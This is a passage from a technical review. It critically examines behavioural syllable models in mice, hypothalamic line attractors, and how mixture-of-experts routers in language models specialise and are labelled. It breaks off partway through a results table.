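Overall, Keypoint-MoSeq agreed with human labels only modestly better than the other methods did. The difference was clearest on CalMS21, a public collection of videos of two interacting mice. Every training run of Keypoint-MoSeq had at least one syllable specific to mounting, one to investigation and one to attack. B-SOiD and VAME reliably captured only mounting, and MotionMapper reliably captured only investigation.

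Researchers have also used syllables to time interventions. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* describes a version of MoSeq that recognises syllables in real time, so an experimenter can alter brain activity as soon as one occurs. According to Weinreb and colleagues, dopamine stimulation timed this way can reinforce individual syllables, which they take as a sign that the brain uses syllables as units. The result shows that a mouse can learn to repeat a movement that the model identifies, but a mouse might also learn to repeat an equally long stretch that starts halfway through one syllable and ends halfway through the next. Reinforcing such stretches for comparison would test whether the boundaries matter to the animal.

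### Choosing the length and the name of a syllable

The typical syllable length of 0.4 seconds depends partly on a "stickiness" parameter, set by the user, that controls how readily one syllable switches to another. In fruit flies, Weinreb and colleagues obtained six modes for the phases of a fast stride at a short timescale, two at a longer one, and a single mode for the whole stride at the longest, and all three descriptions are accurate.

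*Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* (2025) adjusted the parameter until the median syllable lasted about 400 milliseconds. *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy* set it to make the syllables about as long as VAME's states, so their similar lengths are not evidence that the two methods agree. Weinreb and colleagues have better grounds for their choice of timescale, because sudden changes in pose are visible at that timescale before anyone fits a model. They also gave their model artificial data with no distinct blocks, and it did not find distinct syllables.

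The model's syllables also depend on whether points are tracked in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, the model had one syllable for turning and one for rearing. In three dimensions, it had three for turning, distinguished by head position, and six for rearing. The transitions came at similar times in both versions, so their timing was more stable than the categories.

In the social-context study, a syllable's name can fit loosely. The researchers named 32 syllables before analysing the results, basing each name on what most of the syllable's 24 example clips showed. "Dart forward" matched 20 clips, "turn left" 17 and "turn right" 16. Eight of the 17 left turns were also linked to coming down from a rear. If the "turn right" syllable became more common in some condition, the increase could come from the other behaviours seen in a third of its clips.

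Syllables that share a name can also behave differently, and pooling them would hide this. In *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* (2026), three syllables correspond to turns. Two were significantly rarer one day after the injury, but the third was significantly rarer only in the group measured 7 to 42 days after it.

### Softer switching

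Wang and colleagues also applied their Gumbel model to the CalMS21 videos. Like the model of Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, it uses a weighted blend of the modes' rules, so one behaviour can fade into another. Wang and colleagues argue that models with hard switches often flicker between modes when real transitions are slow or noisy.

A five-mode version was trained on 70 recordings and tested on 19. An expert had labelled every frame as attack, investigation, mounting or other. In all 19 test recordings, the version's soft modes matched the labels better than those of a standard recurrent switching model with linear rules.

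Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. To turn modes into labels, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that looks up similar examples. A hard mode gives the classifier one of five values, while a soft mode gives it five weights, which can carry much more information. The soft model could therefore score higher even if the mice changed behaviour abruptly. Keeping only the soft model's highest-weighted mode in each frame would make the comparison fairer. The expert's labels are discrete, so they cannot show whether the transitions are gradual either.

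### A gradual variable inside a mode

Stimulating certain neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus makes male mice attack, yet few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted a recurrent switching model with linear rules to the activity of these neurons in six mice as they met intruders. They compared the model with labels of the animals' behaviour only after fitting it. The model received the distance and angle between the animals as inputs, but versions without these inputs gave similar results.

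Attacks were more likely in one of the model's modes, but that mode lasted 80 seconds at a time on average and an attack lasted five, so "attack mode" would be a poor name for it. A slowly changing quantity inside the mode was more informative. Under a linear rule without input, activity along a given direction of the hidden state is multiplied by λ at each step. It falls to 37% of its starting value in −1/ln λ steps, which is its time constant. With λ = 0.9 that is about 9.5 steps, and with λ = 0.99 about 99.5. In the mice, one direction had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the rest. Activity along it builds up with input and then fades very slowly, so it can rest almost anywhere on a line, an arrangement called a line attractor.

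On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along the slow direction averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a milder form of aggression) and 0.82 during attacks. A simple threshold separated sniffing from attacks with an F1 score of 0.89, and mounting from attacks with a score of 0.74. Thresholds chosen in some mice also worked in others, which makes it less likely that two slowly changing series matched by chance. But the threshold could not separate an attack from sniffing in the second before it. Nair and colleagues therefore interpret this continuous quantity, the most interpretable part of the switching model, as the intensity of an aggressive state that persists between attacks.

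Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). The direction of causation is unclear because long fights might produce the sustained activity that lengthens the estimated time constant. The region also had a slow direction during mating, but mostly different neurons contributed to it, so slow dynamics alone do not indicate aggression.

### Stimulating the neurons that the model picks out

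Nair and colleagues noted that only direct manipulation of the neurons could show whether the region produces these dynamics or receives slow signals from elsewhere. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment. The mice couldn't fight because the microscope required their heads to be fixed, so they watched other mice fight. The researchers fitted the model to the neural activity recorded during this and used it to choose five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow direction and five that contributed to a faster one. They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated the chosen neurons with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

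As the model predicts, pulses along the slow direction added up in eight mice, and pulses along the fast direction faded in seven mice. When the researchers first moved the activity along the slow direction and then pushed it off that line, it returned to its new position on the line instead of the original one. Stimulating random neurons that belonged to neither direction did not move the activity along either one. The slow activity stopped building up after the third pulse, so the line has an end.

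Vinograd and colleagues also checked the model against a separate measurement. They stimulated single neurons to measure how strongly the slow neurons influence one another. The stronger this influence was in a mouse, the longer the time constant the model had estimated for the period when that mouse watched the fights (r² = 0.87 in eight mice).

Together, these results strongly support the model's account of the dynamics within a mode. They don't test the switches between modes or the name "affective state". The stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so that name still rests on what the animals were doing or watching when the neurons were naturally active.

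In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied freely moving female mice. In three mice, they briefly inhibited neurons in the same region during mating. They excluded each period of inhibition and the 20 seconds after it when fitting the model. The inhibition pushed the neural activity off the line, and the activity then returned as the model predicted. A different method of analysis also found the slow direction, and separately trained recurrent networks had the same pattern of resting points, so neither finding depends on the switching model.

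Liu and colleagues suggest that the line represents a lasting state of sexual arousal or drive. A more modest name would be "recent contact with the male", since their simple linear model, whose only inputs were the male's sniffing, mounting and intromission, reproduced the slow activity with an R² of 0.88. But the line attractor disappeared in the non-receptive phases of the females' reproductive cycle. This supports reading the line as a state of the female, unless the males also made less contact on those days.

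## What a language model's router responds to

Researchers can read the rule that a language model's router follows, whereas they have to infer what makes a mouse change modes when they model its behaviour. The router gives each expert the score sᵢ = wᵢ · x, where x is the token's hidden state and wᵢ is a fixed vector. Apart from these scores, only a balancing bias, or noise that some designs add to the input, can affect the choice. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) conclude from this in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that experts specialise because of how the model arranges its hidden states, and that the resulting patterns are at least as hard to interpret as the states themselves.

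### Similar states get similar scores

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the expert vectors. Two tokens with hidden states x and x′ get scores that differ by W(x − x′), so

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. The first proposition sharpens this bound, using the fact that hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions. Let Π project a vector onto the r most important of these. Splitting x − x′ into the part that Π keeps and the part it discards gives

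‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

The last term is small if hidden states vary little in the discarded directions. Two tokens get similar scores if their hidden states are close in the directions in which the data vary most.

Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, (a, b), and the router picks one of two experts, with weight vectors w₁ = (4, 0) and w₂ = (−3, 0). The scores are 4a and −3a, and ‖W‖ is 5.

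| Hidden states | Distance between states | Distance between scores | Experts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 8) | 8 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 and 2 |

The top row is the case the proposition describes. In the middle row, the states are far apart, but only in b, which does not affect routing, so the router sends both tokens to the same experts with the same weights. In the bottom row, the states are as close as in the top row, but they lie on either side of a tie, so they go to different experts.

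The middle row shows that similar expert use does not require similar hidden states, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain it. Their own plots show this too, comparing all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but pairs with different hidden states could have similar or different scores, so the points form a triangle instead of a line. Comparing whole texts produced the same triangle in some of the models.

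When a router chooses among 64 experts using a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, its choice depends on at most 63 directions in that state. Changes in the other 1,985 directions don't affect the choice. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) isolates the directions used for routing in each layer.

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, but they are less reliably sent to the same experts. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the 848 least important of 2,048 directions from the hidden states of tokens in mathematical text, the top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. If an expert is often selected by a narrow margin, a description of it may therefore depend on small details of the hidden state.

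The argument also doesn't require a linear router, since any router that varies smoothly with the hidden state would give nearby states similar scores. It is useful because it constrains how we can interpret an expert. If expert 17 runs mainly on legal text, the hidden states of legal text must differ from those of other text in a direction the router can detect. Hidden states depend on context as well as on the token. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the first layer routed the word "apple" to much the same experts in everyday and programming text, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

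### Balancing hides what tokens have in common

The second proposition concerns training. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared part μ and an individual part ξ, and the individual parts average to zero. For example, two tokens with hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have μ = (10, 0). The router in the table sends both to expert 1. A router with w₁ = (0, 1) and w₂ = (0, −1) sends one token to each expert. So does a router with w₁ = (5, 1) and w₂ = (5, −1), because the shared part adds 50 to both experts' scores and doesn't change which is higher.

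The proof uses a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average routing weights and perfectly even weights of 1/E, where E is the number of experts. When scores are small, the softmax weight of expert i is approximately

gᵢ ≈ 1/E + (sᵢ − s̄)/E

where s̄ is the token's average score over all experts. Averaging over tokens removes the individual parts, so only the scores that come from μ can make the average uneven. The loss is therefore close to zero only if μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score.

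Real training also rewards good predictions, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect routers to weaken shared directions without ignoring them completely. The router of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, fits this expectation. The hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers, but after about layer 11 the router's scores do not, and the router responds less to the shared direction than to the next most important ones. Two models trained without a balancing loss, Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, don't show this pattern. But their developers also used a different optimiser, and in Trinity-Mini the hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

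What tokens share depends on which tokens the balancing loss compares. Large training runs split each batch over many processors and often compute this loss separately on each one, over only a few texts. If those texts are all computer code, being code is one of the things their tokens share, and the loss pushes the router to ignore it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this is why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation by topic.

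Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, trained models that differed only in how many texts expert use was balanced across. With small groups of texts, experts were used about equally often for code, mathematics and English literature, and none received more than 15% of the tokens in any of them. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts received more than 20% of the tokens in mathematical text. The Chinese-language collections shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were among the busiest for code.

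The models also predicted text better. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, widening the balance from 4 texts to 512 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.17 to 8.04. A wider balance covers more tokens as well as more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues also tried computing the balance on tokens drawn at random from the whole batch, using only as many as a small group contains. Perplexity was again 8.04, which means the improvement came from variety rather than the number of tokens. They report only model quality for this version, so there is no direct evidence that variety also restored the specialisation.

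In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured expert specialisation using known categories. They trained small models in 98 configurations on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, each with its own script. For each expert, they calculated the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, excluding tokens, such as digits, that occur in all eight. An expert that drew equally on all the languages would score 12.5%. Balancing expert use over more texts allowed higher scores without leaving experts idle, and the choice among four balancing methods mattered much less.

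A token's script often identifies its language, so languages are easier to separate than subjects such as law and medicine. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained a router that sent whole passages of English, German, French and Italian to experts, but the router did not separate the languages. Falke and colleagues also tested models 35 times larger. A wider balance improved these models' predictions, especially on mathematical and scientific text, but there is no measurement of specialisation at that size.

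Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also cite *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), in which balancing with a bias worked better over larger batches. That result is about how evenly tokens were spread, not what the experts responded to, so it adds little to the much stronger evidence from Qiu and colleagues' experiments. So if a model has no expert for legal text, the way its developers computed the balance may be one reason, and its hidden states may still clearly distinguish legal text from other text.

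### Same question, different experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then looked for specialisation that a person could predict. They took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between each pair of solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either set.

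Expert use overlapped by about 60% between two models' solutions to the same problem. This was about the same as the overlap between one model's solutions to two different problems, and well below the overlap between its repeated attempts at one problem. Which model wrote a solution evidently affects expert use about as much as which problem the solution addresses.

The 60% overlap is hard to judge by itself, because the expected overlap between random sets would also be about 60% if each contained three-quarters of the experts, and about 33% if each contained half. Comparing the three kinds of pair avoids this problem. But all the texts are competition mathematics, so the result is evidence against experts for particular problems or methods, not against an expert for mathematics as a whole.

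A second test measured expert use both while the model Ling-mini read a prompt and while it wrote the answer. The researchers gave it pairs of prompts that differed in the concept to explain, the style of explanation or the language of the answer. Expert use was nearly identical within every pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and became much less similar for others, and nothing in the prompt phase indicated which would happen. Three kinds of pair are too few to show how common each outcome is, but an interpretation based only on prompts may fail when the model writes.

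In the deepest layers of gpt-oss-20b, unrelated prompts used nearly the same experts while the model read them. For example, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost identical sets, which diverged as the model answered the question. The researchers kept only the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, based on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four other topics, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers.

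They suspect that these layers represent what the model is about to write more than what it has read. This model begins its answers in much the same way whatever the question, which would make its final hidden states similar. In support of this, removing the formatting that marks a conversation reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which has no reasoning stage, showed no comparable collapse. A deep expert could therefore appear to respond to any topic when it is responding to the start of an answer.

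### Experts that run on every topic

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that are active regardless of topic. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded the routing weights of three models. In each layer, they kept the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts that run on each token. They then selected those with the best and steadiest ranks. These "standing committees" had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight.

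By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all ended with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, similar routing there would be little evidence that the router responds to subject matter. A check on ordinary web text in ten languages partly addresses this concern. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees that were active across groups of languages and received between 12% and 66% of the weight.

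But the committees mostly had different members. The published lists cover 14 layers for both the exam and the web text. The two committees share one expert in eight of these layers and none in the other six. Committees this small, drawn from 64 experts, would usually share none by chance, so a few experts may be general. The rest qualified on only one dataset, although an expert that runs in every domain can still fail to qualify because it carries less weight.

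Balancing could explain why the members differ. Training evens out traffic among the experts over the training text as a whole, so the router learns to discount features common to that text. Exam questions share a format that most training text lacks, so training does not teach the router to ignore it. An expert that responds to this format would then run in all nine domains, even though it specializes in exam questions.

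Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also found that general experts dominate. They studied three other models on emotion recognition, MMLU and school mathematics, and only a minority of experts were strongly specialized for one of these domains. The domains also come from different datasets, so an expert that seems specialized for mathematics might be responding to the way the problems are written.

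An expert that runs in every domain may still do narrow work. It may respond to commas, or it may respond to one narrow feature in each domain, which Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialisation. In examples from two models, Wang, Xu and colleagues found committee members that responded consistently to words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms were spread over many experts. They suggest that the committee controls reasoning, but the simpler reading is that these experts respond to common words, which every domain contains.

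Suppressing a committee of experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the model's exam accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% across three example layers, each tested separately. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts that carry as much traffic. The drop could therefore be due to the amount of computation removed rather than anything particular about these experts.

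### What a random router would do

Even an untrained router tends to send similar hidden states to the same expert. If it has two experts whose vectors are drawn at random, with no preferred direction, the chance that two hidden states θ degrees apart go to the same expert is 1 − θ/180. That is 94% at 10° and 50% at 90°.

Suppose the hidden states of legal text all lie within 10° of some direction, and those of all other text lie at right angles to it. A router with random weights and two experts would then send one expert, on average, at least 94% of the legal tokens and about half of the rest. With 128 experts and a long list of topics, a researcher could probably find several convincing matches between the random router's experts and topics. A match between an expert and a concept is therefore evidence that the hidden states distinguish the concept, but it doesn't show that the router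 learned to distinguish it.

Training with a random router also works surprisingly well. Fan and colleagues compared a learned router with one frozen at its random starting values and one whose values changed at random at every training step. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) made a similar comparison in *Self-Routing*, but drew new random scores each time the model ran. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out web text for the first study and on Wikipedia text for the second.

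| Router | Fan and colleagues | Mohamud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Random, then frozen | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| Random, changing throughout | 26.9 | 34.6 |

The frozen router does almost as well as the learned one because the rest of the network can adapt to it. As Fan and colleagues point out, earlier layers can learn to represent tokens so that the frozen vectors send them to a suitable expert. When the router keeps changing, those layers have nothing stable to adapt to. Both studies used small models, and the figures in the table come from single runs, so the small gaps between learned and frozen routers mean little.

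Mohamud and colleagues also built a model with no router weights. With eight experts, it uses the last eight numbers of the hidden state as the routing scores. This model performed about as well as the one with a learned router, and its experts had recognisable preferences, including punctuation, numbers, function words and the beginnings of words. Experts can therefore develop such preferences without a learned router, though the network still learned to arrange its hidden states.

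The researchers also plotted the eight numbers used for routing and found that tokens sent to different experts formed clearer groups there than in other parts of the hidden state. Some of that separation is guaranteed, because the largest of those eight numbers determines a token's main expert.

Hash routing is a stricter baseline because it assigns each token to experts by a fixed rule based only on the token's identity. Each expert responds perfectly to a list of words that the model did not learn. Hash routing can't send "bank" to different experts in different contexts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found that a small model with learned routing did, with only 14% overlap between the experts used for a river bank and a central bank. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) likewise holds the written token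 fixed in reasoning models and tests whether its experts still depend on the preceding text. Passing such a test rules out a fixed list of words, but a frozen random router would also pass, because its input is a hidden state that depends on context.

Two other controls also don't test whether random vectors applied to the same hidden states would do as well as the learned router. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether their router separated function words from content words only because function words are more common. The router still separated them at every layer in 15 pairs of words with similar frequencies, which counts against that explanation. In *Beyond the Trace* (2026), expert choices correlated with a measure of a model's stage of reasoning. The correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the pairing between the two, which shows that it wasn't due to chance.

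*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) replaced trained routers in an image model with random ones that ignored the input. Performance fell severely when enough consecutive layers were changed. This drop doesn't show what the trained routers responded to, because the experts had adapted to the inputs they received in training. Sending them arbitrary inputs would do harm even if the original router had been random and frozen.

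There is some evidence that training changes what a router responds to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that trained routers align with the main directions of the hidden states, which random vectors would have no particular tendency to do. When they shuffled or reversed the words of a text, this alignment weakened and the routers became less confident. But these directions need not match concepts that people would name.

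No study appears to have fully compared learned and random routers by scoring both against the same concepts. A researcher could do one version without new training by taking a trained model's hidden states, replacing the expert vectors with random ones, and recording which experts would have been selected. Each random expert's routing score would need adjusting so that it received as many tokens as a real expert, because an expert that receives more tokens also receives more examples of any concept. Repeating the search for the best-matching expert over many random draws would show how high a score chance can produce, for comparison with expert 17's score on legal text.

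The other version would train some models from the start with learned routers and others with frozen routers, then compare how well their experts match the same concepts. If the experts matched equally well with frozen routers, they might still have learned to process legal text differently, but their specialisation would not depend on the router having learned to recognise that text.

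## Written labels for language-model experts

Researchers first tried to name experts by listing the tokens that each one received, and the lists mostly showed patterns of wording and grammar. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, found experts for punctuation, verbs, proper names and numbers in the half of their model that reads the input, but no clear pattern in the half that produces the output. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes some of this specialisation as shallow. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, found that biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in almost the same proportions, although the word "self" in Python code often went to a single expert. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that experts specialised strongly by token but little by subject or programming language.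 Fan and colleagues found that experts specialised weakly by topic, but only when the router sent whole passages to an expert. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, did report experts for particular domains, as did the teams behind the DeepSeek models, according to Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) in *The Expert Strikes Back*. Specialisation by token and by domain can overlap, because subjects differ in vocabulary. In OLMoE, for example, an expert that specialised in family words was among the three busiest in its layer on text from books.

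### Writing a label and scoring it

A token list is hard to summarise when an expert receives thousands of different tokens, and it leaves out their context. In more recent studies, researchers have language models write the descriptions and then test them, a procedure already used on single neurons. They would label expert 17 as follows.

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the tokens for which the router selects expert 17.
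2. Choose some short passages around these tokens, mark the tokens, and give the passages to a language model, the explainer. It writes a description, such as "citations of court cases".
3. Collect new passages, some with tokens that expert 17 processed and some without. Give them and the description to a second language model, the scorer, which decides for each passage whether the marked tokens fit the description.
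4. Compare these decisions with the router's actual choices and compute the F1 score.

The score depends on whether the passages show expert 17's strongest activations or ordinary ones, whether the description is a phrase or a paragraph, and whether positive passages make up half of the test or much less. Two studies from 2026 differed on all of these points and reached different conclusions about whether an expert has one job.

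### Narrow tasks at the strongest moments

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside each expert, which are the entries of the intermediate vector its network computes. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts and loops in code, in six models with experts and six without. They limited each probe to between one and 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is largely dedicated to it. In the models with experts, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger set, whereas probes on the ordinary models usually needed several. Results were cleaner in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, than in Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

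This comparison favours the models with experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert. The experts of OLMoE-1B-7B contain about 1.05 million neurons, while the ordinary model OLMo-7B has about 350,000, so the search covered three times as many candidates in OLMoE. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. They had balanced the positive and negative examples before this step, so the routing could unbalance them again. If 90% of an expert's tokens were verbs, a probe that always predicted "verb" would score 0.95.

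Even when a neuron responds to only one concept, we can learn little from it about how the router chooses experts. An expert could have one neuron for verbs and another for herbs, and it would then run on both.

To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues split 2 million tokens of mixed text into about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the largest value of gᵢ · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of the vector that the expert adds to the hidden state, and kept the top 40. The explainer received 20 of these, together with the words that the expert's output made most likely to come next, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The scorer received 10 of the remaining 20, mixed with 10 strong passages from other experts in the same layer.

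Herbst and colleagues did this for about a thousand experts in three models, and most labels scored above 0.8. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, many scored above 0.9. The label for one expert in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, about closing brackets in LaTeX formulas, scored a perfect 1.0. They conclude that experts carry out narrow tasks and are neither broad specialists in subjects like biology nor simple token processors.

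A high score does not guarantee an accurate label. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" scored 0.88 for another OLMoE expert. Herbst and colleagues examined that expert more closely and found that it responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "uru". These are common in the names that the label describes, but the expert also responded to the company name GuruFocus. The test passages contained too few cases like this to distinguish a response to the letter sequences from a response to non-Western names.

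The low scores often came from labels that were too narrow. For one expert, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, so the explainer wrote a label about common abbreviations. The expert also completed words like "jungle" and "answers", and the label matched only 30% of the test cases.

Other labels are almost interchangeable. In one layer of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, one expert has the label "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms" and another has "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". The labels don't explain why the router would choose one expert over the other. Scoring each expert's passages with its neighbour's label would show how common this problem is.

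The labels also mix what an expert adds with why the router sends tokens to it. One OLMoE expert promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games, such as "raid" and "dungeon", but the tokens it receives are mostly connecting words like "and" and "of". It would look like an expert for common words if judged by those tokens alone. The router may still be responding to the gaming context, because the hidden state of "and" depends on the text before it.

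### Triggers and targets

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert affects the output as its label implies. They picked 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B and had a language model write 20 test sentences from each label. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

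They then calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the score of the target word. In most sentences, the labelled expert ranked first or at least among the top eight. It did not run on 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

Chance accounts for some of this. OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of 64 experts on each token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive 87.5% of the time, and 80% is not evidence that the expert avoids unrelated sentences. Because only eight experts run, an expert also needs to do little more than run and help the target word to rank among the top eight. The more informative result is that the labelled experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them, whereas a random expert would run about one time in eight.

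Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they did not intervene on any expert. The calculation multiplies the expert's output by the direction in the hidden state that favours the target word, and treats the model's final normalisation as if it were linear. It leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. It also doesn't show whether "room" would have been just as likely without the expert, because another part of the model might have supplied the same information. Testing this requires removing the expert and rerunning the model.

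Herbst and colleagues also studied the experts without using written labels. They divided the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They then measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). For the LaTeX expert, the result was 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. They found the same rise across the late layers. They took this as evidence that experts do narrow tasks, because an expert for a whole subject should already stand out with 10 clusters.

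That inference depends on the 10 clusters being subjects, but at least one consists of word stems, such as "analys" and "synth", that occur in any kind of technical text. Finer clusters also tend to raise this measure for every expert that departs from the average, including one that covers a whole subject.

### Unrelated features in one expert

A layer has too few experts to give each fine-grained topic or construction its own, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues call these topics and constructions micro-domains and compare two hypotheses about which ones share an expert. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that micro-domains sharing an expert are related, as anatomy, diseases and surgery are. The superposed specialisation hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated. Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for the second hypothesis.

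One argument extends superposition from neurons to experts, so that micro-domains can share an expert with little interference if they rarely occur together. Text about bruises seldom mentions diodes, so an expert that handles both will rarely have to do both at once. Anatomy and surgery often come up together, so they would interfere with each other if they shared an expert. This argument omits a benefit of grouping related topics, since those that need the same computation can share it. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether tokens go to the same expert because they resemble each other or because they need the same processing.

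The other argument is that load balancing over only a few passages pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. Zoph and colleagues offered this explanation in 2022 for experts that mixed English, French, Japanese and Chinese, because they had balanced their model over groups of two to four passages. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues also support it, since balancing over more varied text brought back some sorting by subject. But if balancing is the main cause, superposed specialisation results partly from a training setting, and models trained with other settings may show less of it.

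To find out what an expert responds to, Lasy and colleagues use the features of a sparse autoencoder. They define an expert's margin as its routing score minus the score it has to beat. In gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of its 32 experts, that is the fourth-highest score among the other experts. If expert 17 scores 2.0 and has to beat 1.6, its margin is 0.4. A feature that contributes 0.5 to this margin is decisive, because without it the expert would not run. If c⁺ is the feature's contribution, with negative values set to zero, then the feature's importance for the expert is

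S = average of c⁺ when the expert runs − average of c⁺ when it does not

The subtraction lowers the rank of features that push towards the expert whether or not the router selects it. Each feature goes to at most one expert.

Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 most important features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single narrow domain, its 20 features would all fall in one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal-sized clusters would occupy 50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters on average. In the one late layer measured in each model, an expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B.

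One would get these counts by drawing 20 features at random from 14 or 15 of the 50 clusters. An expert's features are therefore more alike than a random set, but they still cover a wide range. The prediction of one cluster is too strict, however, because a broad domain like medicine could easily occupy several of the 50. The count also doesn't show how many features fall in each cluster. An expert with ten features about Java and ten unrelated ones would occupy 11 clusters, and so would an expert with no main theme.

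Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral comparison on gpt-oss-20b with 16 kinds of text. Some experts received far more than their share of computer code or scientific papers, but most received each kind roughly in proportion to its overall frequency. This is evidence against experts specializing in whole subjects, but they could still specialize in narrow tasks such as closing brackets, which can come up in several kinds of text.

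### Describing an expert as a list

RouterInterp, the labelling method of Lasy and colleagues, takes the 45 most important features for each expert. For each feature, the explainer receives passages in which the feature is active, some where the expert runs and some where it does not. The contrast should help the explainer describe what brings tokens to the expert, not just what activates the feature. The explainer then merges similar patterns and writes one description.

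The resulting description is often a list of unrelated things. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", electronic components such as diodes and resistors, the last syllables of brand names, and technical writing in general. Another expert's description combines instructions to a C++ compiler with herbs and spices.

The test used 15 passages for each expert with at least one token that the router had sent to it, and 85 in which it never ran. The scorer had to find a specific match between a marked token, in its context, and some part of the description. The table gives average F1 scores for RouterInterp, Herbst and colleagues' procedure on the same test, and a list of the 100 tokens that occur most often with each expert.

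| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
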